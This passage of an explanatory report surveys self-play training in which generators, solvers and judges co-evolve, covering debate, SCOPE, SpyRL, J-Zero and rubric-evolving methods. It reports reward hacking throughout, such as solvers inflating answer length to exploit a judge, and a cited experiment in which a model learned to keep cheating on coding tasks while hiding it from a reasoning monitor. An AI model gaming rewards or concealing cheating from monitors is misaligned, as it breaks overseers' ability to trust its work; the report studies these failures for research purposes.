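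Waiting for events is one way to avoid relying on a judge. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave models the research literature up to 2025 and measured how closely their proposals matched what researchers published in 2026. The models fell well short of the human research communities. A solver can't exploit papers that haven't been written yet, but waiting a year for each reward is too slow for a loop. A proposal may also be excellent even if nobody else thought of it.

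### When the judge is a copy of the solver

A model used as a judge might prefer writing that resembles its own. When copies of one model compete and another copy judges, this preference wouldn't favor either side, because the same model wrote both essays. But the judge would still tend to reward habits it shares with the solver and overlook faults that all the copies have.

Human work could provide stronger opponents, since models still fall short of people on some open-ended tasks. The research group Epoch AI tests models on its staff's regular tasks. These include graphic design and planning research projects, according to *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026). In November 2026, Hong reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. But a judge that preferred its own style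 might rank the human work too low.

### Playing a game that has rules

A developer can train the model on games instead of essays, since a game's rules decide the winner. The developer then hopes that habits learned in the games, such as working through cases and weighing probabilities, will carry over to other tasks. In SPIRAL (2025), Liu, Guertler and colleagues trained language models through self-play on tic-tac-toe, a simple negotiation game and Kuhn poker, which uses only three cards.

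Training a four-billion-parameter model on Kuhn poker alone improved its results by 8.6% on mathematics and 8.4% on general reasoning, more than it gained from imitating 25,000 expert games. Its skills transferred better than those of the hide-and-seek agents.

But those benchmarks have right answers, so the result is weak evidence about essays. Poker doesn't reward clear explanations or penalize dull ones. Training in a checkable domain can even make writing worse. In *From RLVR to RLSVR*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a four-billion-parameter model on mathematics and compared its stories with the untrained model's. The trained model won only 40.9% of the comparisons and also did worse at summarizing. A model trained to summarize won 59.1% of the story comparisons, presumably because both tasks require organizing a long text. GPT-4o judged all these contests, so its preferences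 may have affected the numbers.

A game can therefore help with an open-ended task, such as writing essays, to the extent that the two use the same skills. The game does not score the essays, so someone still has to read them to find out whether it helped.

### Debate before a weaker judge

In *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed a game in which two copies of a model give different answers to a question and then argue, taking turns to make short statements. A human decides which copy gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so each debater gains by exposing the other's errors.

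The original argument for debate is that lying should be harder than refuting a lie. Suppose one debater presents a calculation with 1,000 steps, one of which is wrong. A judge with time to check only one step, chosen at random, would almost certainly miss the error. The other debater can point to the faulty step, so the judge has to check only that one. Irving and colleagues drew an analogy with the theory of computation, showing that a judge with limited time can settle the class of problems called PSPACE by hearing an ideal debate. The same judge can settle only the class NP by checking one side's proof, and most researchers believe NP is much smaller.

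"AI Safety via Debate" also reports a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. The judge was a neural network that saw only six pixels of each image, and it identified 59.4% of the digits when the pixels were random. When two debaters chose the pixels, one arguing for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one, the judge was right 88.9% of the time.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested debate with language models. The debaters could read a long passage and argued for different answers to a question about it, but the judges could not read the passage. Weaker models acting as judges chose the right answer 76% of the time, compared with 48% without a debate. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60%.

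Much of that gain could come from the judges hearing about a passage they couldn't see. The debaters could also mark exact quotations, which a program checked against the text, so the judges had some evidence they could trust. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) found that debate beat direct answering when only the debaters had the relevant text, but that results were mixed on tasks where the judge had the same information. An essay contest usually resembles the second kind of task, since the judge can read both essays in full.

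The main objection to debate is that persuading a judge is different from being right. Training rewards a debater for persuading the judge, so it will favor a misleading argument if it works. But Khan and colleagues found that judges became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive, over the range they tested. However, they made the debaters more persuasive mainly by generating several arguments and choosing the best, which optimizes against the judge much less than a long training run would. The honest debater also has to find the flaw in the other side's argument. If an argument is so long that neither side can locate its error, the judge has to decide mostly by how convincing it sounds.

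Debate can help a judge evaluate the factual claims in an essay or find a step in a plan that wouldn't work, but it can't settle which of two good stories is more moving, because neither side can point to a fact that would decide it. Wang and colleagues also note that most systems use debate to improve the answers of a model already in use, and few use the result as a training reward for general tasks.

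### Hiding a document from the solver

A generator can also have an advantage over the solver because it has read something the solver hasn't. In SPICE (2025), Liu, Jin and colleagues used a single model in both roles. The model reads a document and writes a question with an answer taken from the text, then has to answer the question as the solver without seeing the document. They reported average gains of 8.9% on mathematics and 9.8% on general reasoning.

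The answer comes from the document, so it doesn't depend on what the solver already believes. If the document is wrong, the loop will train the solver to repeat the error. SPICE also needs a short answer that a program can match, which rules out essays and plans.

*SCOPE* keeps the hidden document but replaces the short answer with a rubric. The generator, the solver and the frozen judge all start as copies of one model. One round works like this:

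1. The generator reads a Wikipedia article, searches for related material, and writes a task. It might ask for a long answer, a summary, a plan or a piece of writing.
2. The judge rejects the task if it has no basis in the article or refers to something the solver couldn't identify. Otherwise, it uses the article to write a rubric with three to five criteria.
3. The solver sees only the task. It can search up to five times before it answers.
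4. The judge marks each criterion as met or not met, and the score is the share that the answer meets. An answer that meets three of four criteria scores 0.75.
5. The generator earns the most when the solver's average score is 0.5 and nothing when it is 0 or 1. After training the generator, the loop trains the solver on new tasks with average scores between 0.2 and 0.8.

Suppose the article describes a city's flood defenses and the task is to explain why they failed. The rubric might require the date of an inspection and the name of the gate that jammed. The solver can't guess these details from the task, so it has to find them and work them into an explanation. The judge only has to compare the answer with facts it already has, so it doesn't need to be a better writer than the solver.

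The developers trained three models with seven or eight billion parameters. They compared the method with ordinary reinforcement learning on about 9,000 selected prompts, some with rubrics, using the same judge. The table shows average scores on eight open-ended benchmarks and on seven benchmarks of short factual questions.

| Starting model | Open-ended: before | Selected prompts | SCOPE | Short questions: before | Selected prompts | SCOPE |
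|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.4 | 33.4 | 34.8 | 45.9 | 56.3 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 37.7 | 41.5 | 43.1 | 54.0 | 60.7 | 61.8 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 30.7 | 39.0 | 38.5 | 40.0 | 48.6 | 49.2 |

SCOPE raised the average score on open-ended tasks by 5.4 to 10.4 points without using any of the selected prompts. The largest gains were on research tasks, where finding information matters most. It also raised creative writing scores for all three models, while training on the selected prompts lowered them for two. SCOPE beat DR Tulu, a research model trained with rubrics from a much stronger model, on four of the eight benchmarks, but DR Tulu led on the research-heavy ones.

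Another language model, GPT-5.4 mini, scored the open-ended benchmarks and may share some of the judge's preferences. The short questions have known answers, so the results on them are stronger evidence that the solver improved. But these questions mostly test whether the solver can find and use information, not whether it writes well.

### What SCOPE needed to keep working

The developers removed parts of the method one at a time with Qwen3-8B. The table shows the open-ended average after three rounds.

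| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Full method | 43.1 |
| Generator frozen after the first round | 40.5 |
| No checks on the generator's tasks | 37.4 |
| No penalty for long answers | 32.8 |
| Untrained model | 37.7 |

When the generator was frozen, the tasks became too easy. The solver's average rubric score rose to 0.71 by the third round, compared with 0.48 when the generator kept learning. Without the checks, the generator wrote generic tasks that did not draw on the source document. The solver still got middling scores on them, so the generator received its full reward while the tasks became more alike and the solver learned less from them.

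The version with no length penalty shows over-optimization most clearly. The judge tended to score longer answers higher, so the solver's answers kept getting longer. Eventually the solver cut back on its reasoning to leave more room for the answer, and training collapsed. The full method prevents this by multiplying the rubric score by a factor that stays at 1 up to a set length and then falls smoothly toward a minimum. This worked because the developers already knew about the bias. The versions' scores stayed fairly close through the second round and separated only in the third, so a shorter experiment would have missed most of the damage.

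*SCOPE* tested the judge's two jobs, writing rubrics and grading answers, separately with models ranging from 4 billion to 32 billion parameters. Changing the size of the grader moved the solver's average by only 0.7 points. Using the smallest model to write the rubrics lowered the average by 2.8 points, while using the largest raised it by only 0.5. The smallest model's rubrics often left out facts from the document. In the flood example, it might have asked only whether the answer discussed the causes of the failure, which almost any answer on the subject would do. *SCOPE* concludes that writing specific rubrics is the bottleneck. The test covered only one round of solver training, so the grader could still matter more as the answers improve.

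The solver improved at both searching and writing answers during training. The developers measured each improvement by combining searches from one stage of training with answer-writing from another. On HotpotQA, where a question requires facts from several articles, the later solver's searches raised the score by 3.6 points and its answer-writing raised it by 0.9. On simpler factual questions, answer-writing helped more, raising the score by 2.7 points compared with 0.6 for searches.

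In a longer run of six rounds, Qwen3-8B reached 44.8. It gained 5.4 points in the first three rounds and only 1.7 in the next three. A ceiling imposed by the frozen judge would produce this slowdown, but a generator running out of useful tasks might also produce it.

A rubric based on a document can check whether an answer includes certain facts and addresses certain points, but not whether the document is correct, a plan would work, or a reader would finish an essay. Two answers that meet every criterion get the same score even if one is much better written. An original argument that isn't in the document can score lower than a dutiful summary.

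### Turning part of the task into something checkable

Many tasks mix requirements that are easy to check with others that aren't. A request for a product description might specify a word limit, three features to mention and a friendly tone. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) splits such requests into checklists and rewards an answer for each item it satisfies. A model learns to judge the items, and tests with exact rules then measure whether the solver has improved. The method raised scores on IFEval, an instruction-following benchmark, by up to 11.1 points.

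The checklist gives the solver something to learn from even when no answer satisfies every item, and averaging over the items reduces the effect of individual judging errors. But it also rewards incomplete answers, so one that meets four of five requirements may earn 0.8 even if missing the fifth makes it useless. When the same model wrote and judged the answers, it became too lenient and inflated its scores unless the training included a safeguard against this. The checklist also leaves out any quality that nobody thought to list.

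Wang and colleagues instead build a game around an open-ended task, in which players guess a hidden fact that a program has recorded. Their method, SpyRL, resembles the party game *Who Is the Spy?* Five players, all using the same model, summarize a report or write a story from a prompt. Four players, the civilians, get the whole text, and the fifth, the spy, gets a copy with 20% missing. Each player then reads all five answers and votes for the one that seems to come from the spy. The program chose the spy, so it can check each vote.

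A voter earns 1 for identifying the spy and 0 otherwise. A writer's reward depends on the votes its answer attracts. If the spy gets $m_s$ votes, civilian $j$ gets $m_j$, and the four civilians get an average of $\bar{m}$, the rewards are

$$r_s = -\beta(m_s - \bar{m}), \qquad r_j = \frac{\beta}{4}(m_s - \bar{m}) - \lambda(m_j - \bar{m})$$

where $\beta$ and $\lambda$ set the strength of the two kinds of competition. Suppose both are 1, the spy gets three votes, one civilian gets two and the others get none. The average civilian has 0.5 votes, so the spy earns −2.5. The civilian with two votes earns −0.875, and the other three earn 1.125 each. The rewards add up to zero. A civilian whose answer looks as if it came from an incomplete text therefore loses reward even when the majority identifies the spy.

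The spy has a harder job, so its low rewards don't necessarily mean that it wrote badly for that role. SpyRL corrects for this by comparing each player's reward with what that role usually gets. With the correction, the four-billion-parameter model's average on seven reasoning benchmarks rose from 41.4 to 50.4. Without it, the average fell to 37.5.

Unlike the other writing results so far, SpyRL's include a test with human readers. Ten doctoral students ranked anonymous answers to 400 creative-writing prompts from two sets. They preferred SpyRL's answer to the untrained model's 80% of the time on one set and 85% on the other, and to the answer from a model trained with Absolute Zero 74% and 72% of the time. This is good evidence that the game improved the writing, at least for a small model, as judged by a small group of readers.

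Wang and colleagues also compared SpyRL with training on rubric scores from an outside judge. GPT-4o chose the winner of each comparison. On one set of prompts, SpyRL won 59.3% of comparisons against a model trained with a 27-billion-parameter judge, and 48.9% against a model trained with GPT-4o as the judge. Using GPT-4o for training cost about $900. The second comparison may be unfair to SpyRL because GPT-4o was evaluating a model it had helped to train.

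Only the voters' reward can be checked against the hidden identity. The writers' reward still comes from opinions, and voters look for signs of missing information, not poor writing. In 100 games of summarizing and 100 of creative writing, GPT-4o tended to rank answers lower when they attracted more votes. But a summary can include everything important and still be tedious. Civilians could also learn to mention a minor detail from the part of the text the spy is most likely to be missing, which would protect them from suspicion without improving the answer.

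The voters also have to improve with the writers. Wang and colleagues tested this on a version of the game in which players write and solve mathematics problems, so that a separate benchmark, Math500, could measure progress exactly. The model started at 68.2%. When they froze the voters and trained only the writers, it reached 72.2% after 60 rounds and only 72.3% after 100. It reached 79.5% when both kept learning.

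## Training the judge alongside the model

SpyRL's voters could keep learning because the program recorded who the spy was. A judge of essays or advice has no such record to learn from. A solver eventually improves beyond what a frozen judge can assess, but training the judge on its own verdicts doesn't reveal which of them are wrong.

Suppose a judge scores a long, empty essay 1.2 and a short, good one 0.7. The Bradley–Terry formula converts this gap of 0.5 into a 62% chance that the long essay is better. If the judge then trains on its own verdict, the training loss falls only when the gap widens. At a gap of 2, the judge gives the long essay an 88% chance. Training on more pairs labeled this way would only strengthen its preference for length. To improve, the judge needs labels that don't depend on its own scores.

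### Two earlier attempts

*Generative Adversarial Networks* (2014), by Ian Goodfellow and colleagues, got these labels from real data. One network turns random numbers $z$ into images, $G(z)$. A second network, the discriminator, sees a mixture of these images and real photographs, and estimates the probability $D(x)$ that an image $x$ is real. Training adjusts the discriminator to raise

$$\log D(x) + \log\big(1 - D(G(z))\big)$$

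where $x$ is a real photograph. The first network trains to lower the second term, which it does by making images that the discriminator takes for photographs. The labels are always right, because the program knows where each image came from.

For a fixed image-making network, the best possible discriminator is

$$D^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x) + p_g(x)}$$

where $p_{\text{data}}$ and $p_g$ measure how common an image is among real and generated ones. An image three times as common among real photographs gets 0.75. In the ideal outcome the two distributions match, and the discriminator answers one-half for every image. The proof assumes networks of unlimited capacity, however, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017), an overview of the field, calls adversarial networks notoriously hard to train.

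One difficulty is that the two networks pull the same quantity in opposite directions, as *Convergence Problems with Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)* (2018) explains. A game with two numbers shows what can go wrong. One player adjusts $u$ to make the product $uv$ smaller, and the other adjusts $v$ to make it larger. The equilibrium is at $u = v = 0$. If both players take a step of size $\eta$ at the same time, their squared distance from the equilibrium becomes

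$$(u - \eta v)^2 + (v + \eta u)^2 = (1 + \eta^2)(u^2 + v^2)$$

After 500 steps with $\eta = 0.1$, the players are about 12 times as far from the equilibrium as when they started, even though each always moved in the direction that helped it. Correct labels therefore don't guarantee that a judge and the model it judges will converge.

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), a single language model wrote answers, scored them by following a judging prompt, and trained on the resulting preferences. Over several rounds, it got better at both following instructions and judging. The improvement would probably level off in realistic use, according to the paper. Chu and colleagues warn that training on the judge's own choices may also strengthen its biases.

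*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyzes a simplified version in which the reward for an answer is the logarithm of the probability that the model already gives it:

$$r_t(y \mid x) = \log \pi_t(y \mid x)$$

Suppose a model gives a wrong answer 60% of the time and the right one 40% of the time. The rewards are about −0.51 for the wrong answer and −0.92 for the right one. If each round multiplies an answer's probability by the exponential of its current reward and then rescales, the wrong answer's share rises from 60% to 69%, 84% and 96% over three rounds. The right answer would have risen in the same way if it had started at 60%, so this reward has the same weakness as a majority vote.

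### How J-Zero trains three models

J-Zero, like an adversarial network, labels answers by how they were made. It has no real data for comparison, so it has to assume that one way of producing an answer works better than another. Each iteration trains the generator for 5 steps, the solver for 15 and the judge for 8:

1. The generator writes tasks, such as a request for a resignation email. The solver answers each task several times, and the judge scores every answer from 0 to 1. If the average score is $\bar{r}$, and $c$ of the $N$ tasks in the batch belong to the same group of similarly worded tasks, the generator earns
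$$\max\left(0,\; 1 - \bar{r} - \lambda\frac{c}{N}\right)$$
where $\lambda$ sets the penalty for repetition. A task in the wrong format earns a negative reward.
2. The generator writes a larger pool of tasks, and the program keeps those whose answers differ most in score.
3. The solver trains with GRPO to raise the judge's scores on these tasks.
4. The program builds pairs of answers to new tasks, and the judge trains on them with the Bradley–Terry loss.

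The reward in the first step favors tasks that nobody could answer well. The second step removes many of them, because the answers to an impossible task tend to get similarly low scores.

The judge trains on equal numbers of two kinds of answer pairs. In the first, the solver's answer counts as better than the generator's answer to the same task, because only the solver has trained to answer tasks. In the second, the generator splits a task into three to five subtasks, the solver completes each one, and the generator combines the results. For a family trip to Paris, the subtasks included transport, hotels, activities and restaurants. The combined answer counts as better than the solver's direct answer, so the judge's training data includes work that should be above the solver's usual standard.

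Neither assumption is always true. Chu and colleagues used an outside model, Claude Opus 4.8, to choose the better answer in each pair. It chose the solver's answer over the generator's 87.9% of the time in the first iteration and about 66% later, because both models struggled as the tasks became harder and their answers became closer in quality. It chose the decomposed answers only 21.1% of the time at first, and less than half the time through the third iteration, because the solver could not yet complete the subtasks reliably. Later it chose them about 70–80% of the time.

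Chu and colleagues conclude that the judge always has a usable signal, since one kind of pair is reliable early and the other late. But the judge trains on both kinds throughout, and only about 54.5% of the labels in the first iteration matched Opus's verdicts, barely better than chance. A developer could check a sample of the decomposed answers in each iteration and leave them out of training until they usually beat the answers they are paired with.

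### What moving the judge added

The table shows average scores for a four-billion-parameter solver on checkable and open-ended benchmarks.

| Version | Checkable | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 44.91 | 9.58 |
| R-Zero | 49.64 | 12.66 |
| J-Zero with a frozen judge | 52.72 | 16.37 |
| J-Zero without decomposed-answer pairs | 53.20 | 18.71 |
| J-Zero without solver-over-generator pairs | 53.68 | 19.55 |
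| Full J-Zero | 54.38 | 20.81 |

Freezing the judge lowered scores by 1.66 points on checkable benchmarks and 4.44 on open-ended ones. The frozen version kept pace with the full version for three iterations and then leveled off, while the full version was still improving at the tenth. The solver may have reached the frozen judge's limit. The poor quality of the early labels may also explain why training the judge on them made little difference at first.

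The judge also improved on RM-Bench, a separate test with its own labels. Its average accuracy rose from 92.6% to 94.0%, and its accuracy on the hardest pairs rose from 85.1% to 89.9%. In those pairs the better answer has the plainer style, so a judge that had learned to reward polish would have done worse. These results are better evidence of improvement than the judge's accuracy on J-Zero's own pairs, whose labels are sometimes wrong.

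### Whether J-Zero uses "zero data"

J-Zero uses no outside tasks or answers during training, but its judge starts as Skywork-Reward-V2, an existing reward model with eight billion parameters trained on preferences curated by people and AI systems. Those preferences influence the solver through the judge's scores.

Parts of J-Zero other than judge training may account for much of its improvement. A version with a frozen judge achieved 82% of the full method's gain on checkable benchmarks and 60% on open-ended ones. It also beat R-Zero, which had no reward model to start from. Only the comparison with the frozen-judge version isolates the effect of training the judge, because J-Zero differs from R-Zero in several ways.

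Even that comparison depends partly on other models, because Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma 4 31B scored the open-ended benchmarks. They may favor some of the same kinds of answers as the judge. Chu and colleagues also used the benchmarks to decide when to stop training, which tends to make the final scores slightly higher than they would be on new tests.

The benefit varies between models. When a three-billion-parameter Llama model replaced the solver and generator, J-Zero raised the open-ended score only from 16.97 to 17.32. With the original solver and a smaller judge, training the judge added 1.66 points to the overall average instead of 3.05. None of the models had more than eight billion parameters, so it is unknown whether the method would help a much larger model.

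### Judges that learn from correct answers

When a program can check the final answer, the judge can learn from real outcomes. A judge is still useful in this case because a correct answer doesn't show which steps of the solution were sound. In *RL Tango* (2025), the solver writes a mathematical solution in steps, and a language model judges each step before giving an overall verdict. The judge is trained without labels for the individual steps. It gets a reward of 1 if its overall verdict matches the known result, plus a smaller reward for following the required format.

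The solver earns reward for a correct final answer and for each step the judge accepts. In a solution with $K$ steps, each accepted step adds $1/K$ and each rejected step subtracts $1/K$, so five accepted steps out of six give a total step reward of 4/6. In the main experiments, the weight on the step rewards fell from 0.1 to 0.001 during training so that the solver would gain less reward by exploiting the judge.

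The judge also found a shortcut early in training, when most solutions were wrong and it could earn reward by rejecting all of them. If 90 of 100 solutions are wrong, a judge that always answers "incorrect" is right 90% of the time, but its answers don't help the solver learn which steps are better. *RL Tango* prevented this by weighting each outcome in inverse proportion to the square root of its frequency, so that the rarer outcome counts more. In this example, each right solution counts three times as much as each wrong one.

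After 200 solver training steps, a seven-billion-parameter model averaged 46.1% on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 37.0% for ordinary GRPO. A smaller experiment tested what happens when either the solver or the judge stops learning, using two 1.5-billion-parameter models and a task that required joining the last letters of several words. When the judge was frozen, its poor feedback held the solver back, and the solver ended up performing worse than one trained without a judge. When the solver was frozen, the judge soon stopped improving because it kept seeing the same kinds of solution.

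*RL Tango* needed 455,000 mathematics problems with known answers. Its method can help a judge explain why a solution failed, but essays have no answer key, and the method can't supply one.

### Rewarding a rubric for telling answers apart

Another option is to keep the judge frozen and train the model that writes its rubrics. *EvoLM* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2026) uses one 8-billion-parameter model as both solver and rubric writer, and a 1.7-billion-parameter model as the frozen judge. Training alternates between the solver and rubric-writer roles every 50 steps.

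If $a^+$ is the answer assumed to be better, $a^-$ the other, and $J$ the judge's score under the new rubric, the rubric writer earns

$$0.7\big(J(a^+) - J(a^-)\big) + 0.3F$$

where $F$ is 1 if the rubric has the right format and 0 otherwise. A well-formed rubric that leads the judge to score the answers 0.9 and 0.4 earns 0.65. One that gives both answers 0.7 earns only 0.3. In the main version, the better answer is simply the later one. The program pairs an answer from the current solver with one that the solver wrote 20 to 100 training steps earlier.

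The solver averaged 69.3% on 12 benchmarks, most of which have checkable answers, when it trained alongside the rubric writer. It averaged 68.3% when the rubric writer finished training first, and 66.7% with rubrics from GPT-4.1. These gaps are small, and changing the size of the judge moved the average between 66.5% and 69.3% with no clear pattern, so a one-point advantage is weak evidence for training the solver and rubric writer together.

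The result for a fixed reward model is harder to dismiss. A model from the same Skywork family as J-Zero's judge scored 86.4% on RewardBench 2, a test of judging, while the trained rubrics scored 46.0%. Yet the solver trained with the Skywork model averaged 59.7%. A judge can do well on a fixed set of answers and still fail when a solver is trained to maximize its scores. J-Zero may have avoided such a large loss with its frozen judge because its solver trained for only about 150 steps, compared with 500 here, though the solvers and training tasks also differed.

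The rubrics became more specific during training. For a geometry problem, one rubric gave 80% of the weight to whether the answer stated "the correct maximum area of 144". The small judge then only had to look for a number instead of checking a proof. But the rubric writer has to solve the problem first. If it calculates the wrong area, the judge will reject correct solutions, and the solver may well make the same mistake because it is the same model.

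Li and colleagues also compared the trained rubrics with rubrics that experts wrote for health and research questions. The trained rubrics ranked pairs of answers in the same order as the experts' rubrics 58.4% of the time on health questions and 59.3% on research questions, compared with 52.5% and 51.0% for GPT-4.1's rubrics. Chance agreement is about 50%, so the benefit of training carried over only slightly to these questions.

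### Deciding when to change the rubric

A fixed schedule can change the rubric too late or for no good reason. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, ran EvoLM's schedule for 1,000 steps. Through step 800, between 27% and 32% of the groups of answers had identical scores, which gave GRPO no signal. By step 1,000 the share had risen to 44%. Between steps 500 and 1,000, the average score on five benchmarks rose only from 60.8 to 61.0.

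When a group of answers gets nearly equal scores, the RACE method first checks why. If the answers themselves are nearly the same, it leaves them out of training. If they differ but the rubric doesn't separate them, it saves them for training the rubric writer. RACE switches to training the rubric writer when many groups have scores that are both high and nearly equal, and returns to training the solver when the rubric writer stops improving. It averaged 73.0 on eight benchmarks, compared with 71.3 for EvoLM. About a quarter of its groups gave no signal.

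But RACE reintroduces the circularity that EvoLM was designed to avoid, because it takes the order of each saved pair from the old rubric's scores. Suppose the old rubric scored two answers 0.81 and 0.80. A new rubric that scores them 0.9 and 0.6 earns the maximum reward, while one that reverses their order is penalized, even if the second answer is better. RACE can therefore make a rubric more decisive without making it more accurate. Its rubrics still scored higher than EvoLM's on RewardBench 2, at 49.2% against 46.0%.

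*EvoRS* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) can change how scores are calculated as well as the rubric, because adding a criterion may not be enough. If an essay invents statistics, a new criterion for evidence might lower its overall score only slightly, whereas a separate penalty can lower it a lot. Every five training steps, a language-model agent reviews recent answers and proposes changes to the criteria, the scoring method or the way scores are combined. The program tests each proposal on the same saved answers and adopts the best one only if it fixes the problem without spoiling scores that were already sound.

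After training with EvoRS, 6.5% of the model's final answers on writing tasks showed known forms of reward hacking, compared with 7.7% before training and 13.8% after training with a fixed rubric. Three outside models gave its writing 57.0, only slightly above the 56.3 for the model trained with a fixed rubric. The difference was larger for role-play, where the EvoRS model scored 65.7 and the fixed-rubric model scored 59.9, below the untrained model's 60.9.

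When a new run used EvoRS's final scoring system from the start, the results fell to 56.3 for writing and 60.6 for role-play. A scoring system that suits a trained solver may therefore be a poor fit for one that is just starting, which is a stronger argument for changing the system during training than the final scores alone.

The third method, HarnessRL, matches each problem to a different remedy. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) compared rubric scores with the preferences of a stronger model during ordinary GRPO training. Only 38.4% of pairs of answers had scores that agreed with those preferences at the end. HarnessRL looks for three causes:

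- If no attempt meets a criterion, the solver gets hints while it practices.
- If every attempt meets the criteria, the task appears less often.
- If a criterion rewards something superficial, the rubric changes.

Each remedy must pass a test on the current solver. For example, a new version of a superficial criterion must lower the average score of the saved answers by at least 3.1 points out of 100, a larger drop than repeated grading would usually produce by chance. Late in training, 1.6% of rubric changes undid a recent change, compared with 14.1% without the test.

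HarnessRL beat the strongest competing method by 2.8 points with a 4-billion-parameter solver and by 3.1 points with a 9-billion-parameter solver on five benchmarks from outside the training set, four of which did not use the training judge. Agreement with the stronger model rose to 48.9%, so about half the pairs still gave either no signal or an unreliable one. Each training step also used about 1.6 times the resources of a GRPO step.

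On one task, the average reward fell from 100 to 32.8 because the rubric had become stricter, even though the stronger model's rating of the answers rose from 58.1 to 61.0. When a judge can change, its scores alone don't show whether the solver is improving.

### When judge and solver settle on a shortcut

A judge that moves can keep up with the solver and still lead it in the wrong direction. Suppose the solver discovers that the judge likes answers that end by claiming to have met every requirement. The sentence adds nothing, but 80% of the solver's current answers include it, compared with 30% of its earlier ones. If the loop assumes that later answers are better, it will produce many pairs in which only the later answer has the sentence. With independently chosen answers, the share of such pairs among all those where exactly one answer has it is

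$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.7}{0.8 \times 0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.2} \approx 0.90$$

The sentence is therefore on the winning side nine times out of ten in the judge's training data, and the judge learns to reward it more. The solver then uses it more often, which makes it look like a mark of quality in the next set of pairs. Both models improve by the loop's own measures. If the judge were frozen, the solver could still exploit its bias but couldn't strengthen it.

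J-Zero's first kind of pair has the same weakness. The solver has been trained to score well with the judge and the generator hasn't, so the solver's answers will contain more of whatever the judge wrongly rewards. The decomposed answers offer some protection because the same solver writes both answers in each pair. But an answer assembled from several parts may tend to be longer, which could teach the judge to reward length. The improvement on RM-Bench's hardest pairs suggests that J-Zero was not consistently favoring polished answers by the tenth iteration.

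The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) warns that judges and solvers that adapt to each other often converge on shared blind spots. It describes an experiment in which developers used a monitor to read a model's written reasoning and catch it cheating on coding tasks. When the monitor's verdict became part of the reward, the model could learn to keep cheating without mentioning it in its reasoning. The survey also reports that repeatedly refreshing a reward model reduces over-optimization only with some ways of choosing the new data and updating the model.

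More frequent updates are therefore not enough on their own. The loop also needs checks that are kept out of training and some labels that neither the judge nor the solver can influence, such as human preferences on a sample of recent answers.

### Choosing a judge

A short run may not need a judge that is trained alongside the model, since J-Zero's frozen judge did about as well as the trained one for three iterations. For longer runs, a developer can keep the judge frozen for a while, review it, and then replace it. Feng, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue for this approach in *Reward Engine*. If the judge stays fixed within a round, a higher score must come from a change in the work rather than the standard.

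Feng and colleagues' system builds a set of checks for each office task, such as recalculating a completion rate from the original spreadsheet. It first tests the checks on examples with known faults, and it accepts a repair to them only if they still correctly judge every example they judged correctly before. On two benchmarks, the resulting scores reversed the official graders' order for 17.7% and 19.5% of pairs. However, language models label the test examples, so if a label is wrong and the checks agree with it, the system rejects any repair that would correct that judgment. Feng and colleagues used the checks to revise and select work, but did not test them as a training reward.

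Co-training makes the most sense when the loop has a steady supply of labels that the judge did not produce. Known answers are the best source. Assumptions about which answer is better can also work, but developers have to keep checking them. They may be wrong from the start, as with J-Zero's decomposed answers, or become less reliable later.

| Judge | When it fits | What it needs | Warning signs |
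|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | Short runs, or a judge well ahead of the solver | Corrections for known biases, and a limit on training time | Scores bunch together near the top, or keep rising while outside ratings stall |
| Periodically refreshed | Longer runs that can pause for review | New outside labels, and old test cases that each new judge must still get right | New versions undo earlier changes, or most scores are tied long before the next refresh |
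| Co-trained | Long runs with a steady supply of independent labels | Known outcomes, or pairs whose assumed order outside readers regularly confirm | The judge gives everything the same verdict, or judge and solver both improve on the loop's measures while outside readers disagree with the judge more often |

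## Measuring progress when both sides change

Scoring only contests between the current versions of each side can't show whether a co-evolving system is improving, even if the judge is always right. Suppose a solver succeeds at half of its generator's tasks in every round of a long run. Both sides may have improved at the same rate, stood still, or got worse together. Many loops also reward the generator for keeping the solve rate near one-half, so they are designed to produce a steady solve rate.

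A change in the score is also hard to interpret. If the solver succeeds more often, it may have become stronger, or the tasks may have become easier. In *Unpicking Tartan CIAO Plots*, Cartlidge and Bullock (2004) call graphs of such relative scores over time "effectively meaningless".

### Two matrices with the same training log

Researchers get around this by saving old versions of each side and playing versions from different times against one another. In the example below, sides A and B start equally strong, and each gains one unit of Bradley–Terry strength per round. Each number is the percentage of matches that the row's version of A wins against the column's version of B.

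| Steady progress | B1 | B2 | B3 | B4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 50 | 27 | 12 | 5 |
| A2 | 73 | 50 | 27 | 12 |
| A3 | 88 | 73 | 50 | 27 |
| A4 | 95 | 88 | 73 | 50 |

Now suppose both sides play rock in round 1, paper in round 2, scissors in round 3 and rock again in round 4. A draw counts as half a win.

| Cycle | B1 | B2 | B3 | B4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 50 | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| A2 | 100 | 50 | 0 | 100 |
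| A3 | 0 | 100 | 50 | 0 |
| A4 | 50 | 0 | 100 | 50 |

In both matrices, every entry on the diagonal from top left to bottom right is 50%. These entries are the matches between versions from the same round, which are the only ones in the training log. Testing each version against the previous round's opponent doesn't distinguish the matrices either, because A2 beats B1, A3 beats B2 and A4 beats B3 in both.

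The columns do separate them, because each column keeps one opponent fixed and so its numbers are comparable. Under steady progress, A's results against B1 rise from 50 to 73, 88 and 95. In the cycle they go from 50 to 100, 0 and 50, and A4's row is identical to A1's, so three rounds of training returned A to where it started. If both sides had weakened by one unit per round, the first matrix would be flipped across its diagonal, and A4 would win only 5% of its matches against B1. If neither side had changed, every entry would be 50.

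### Playing against the past

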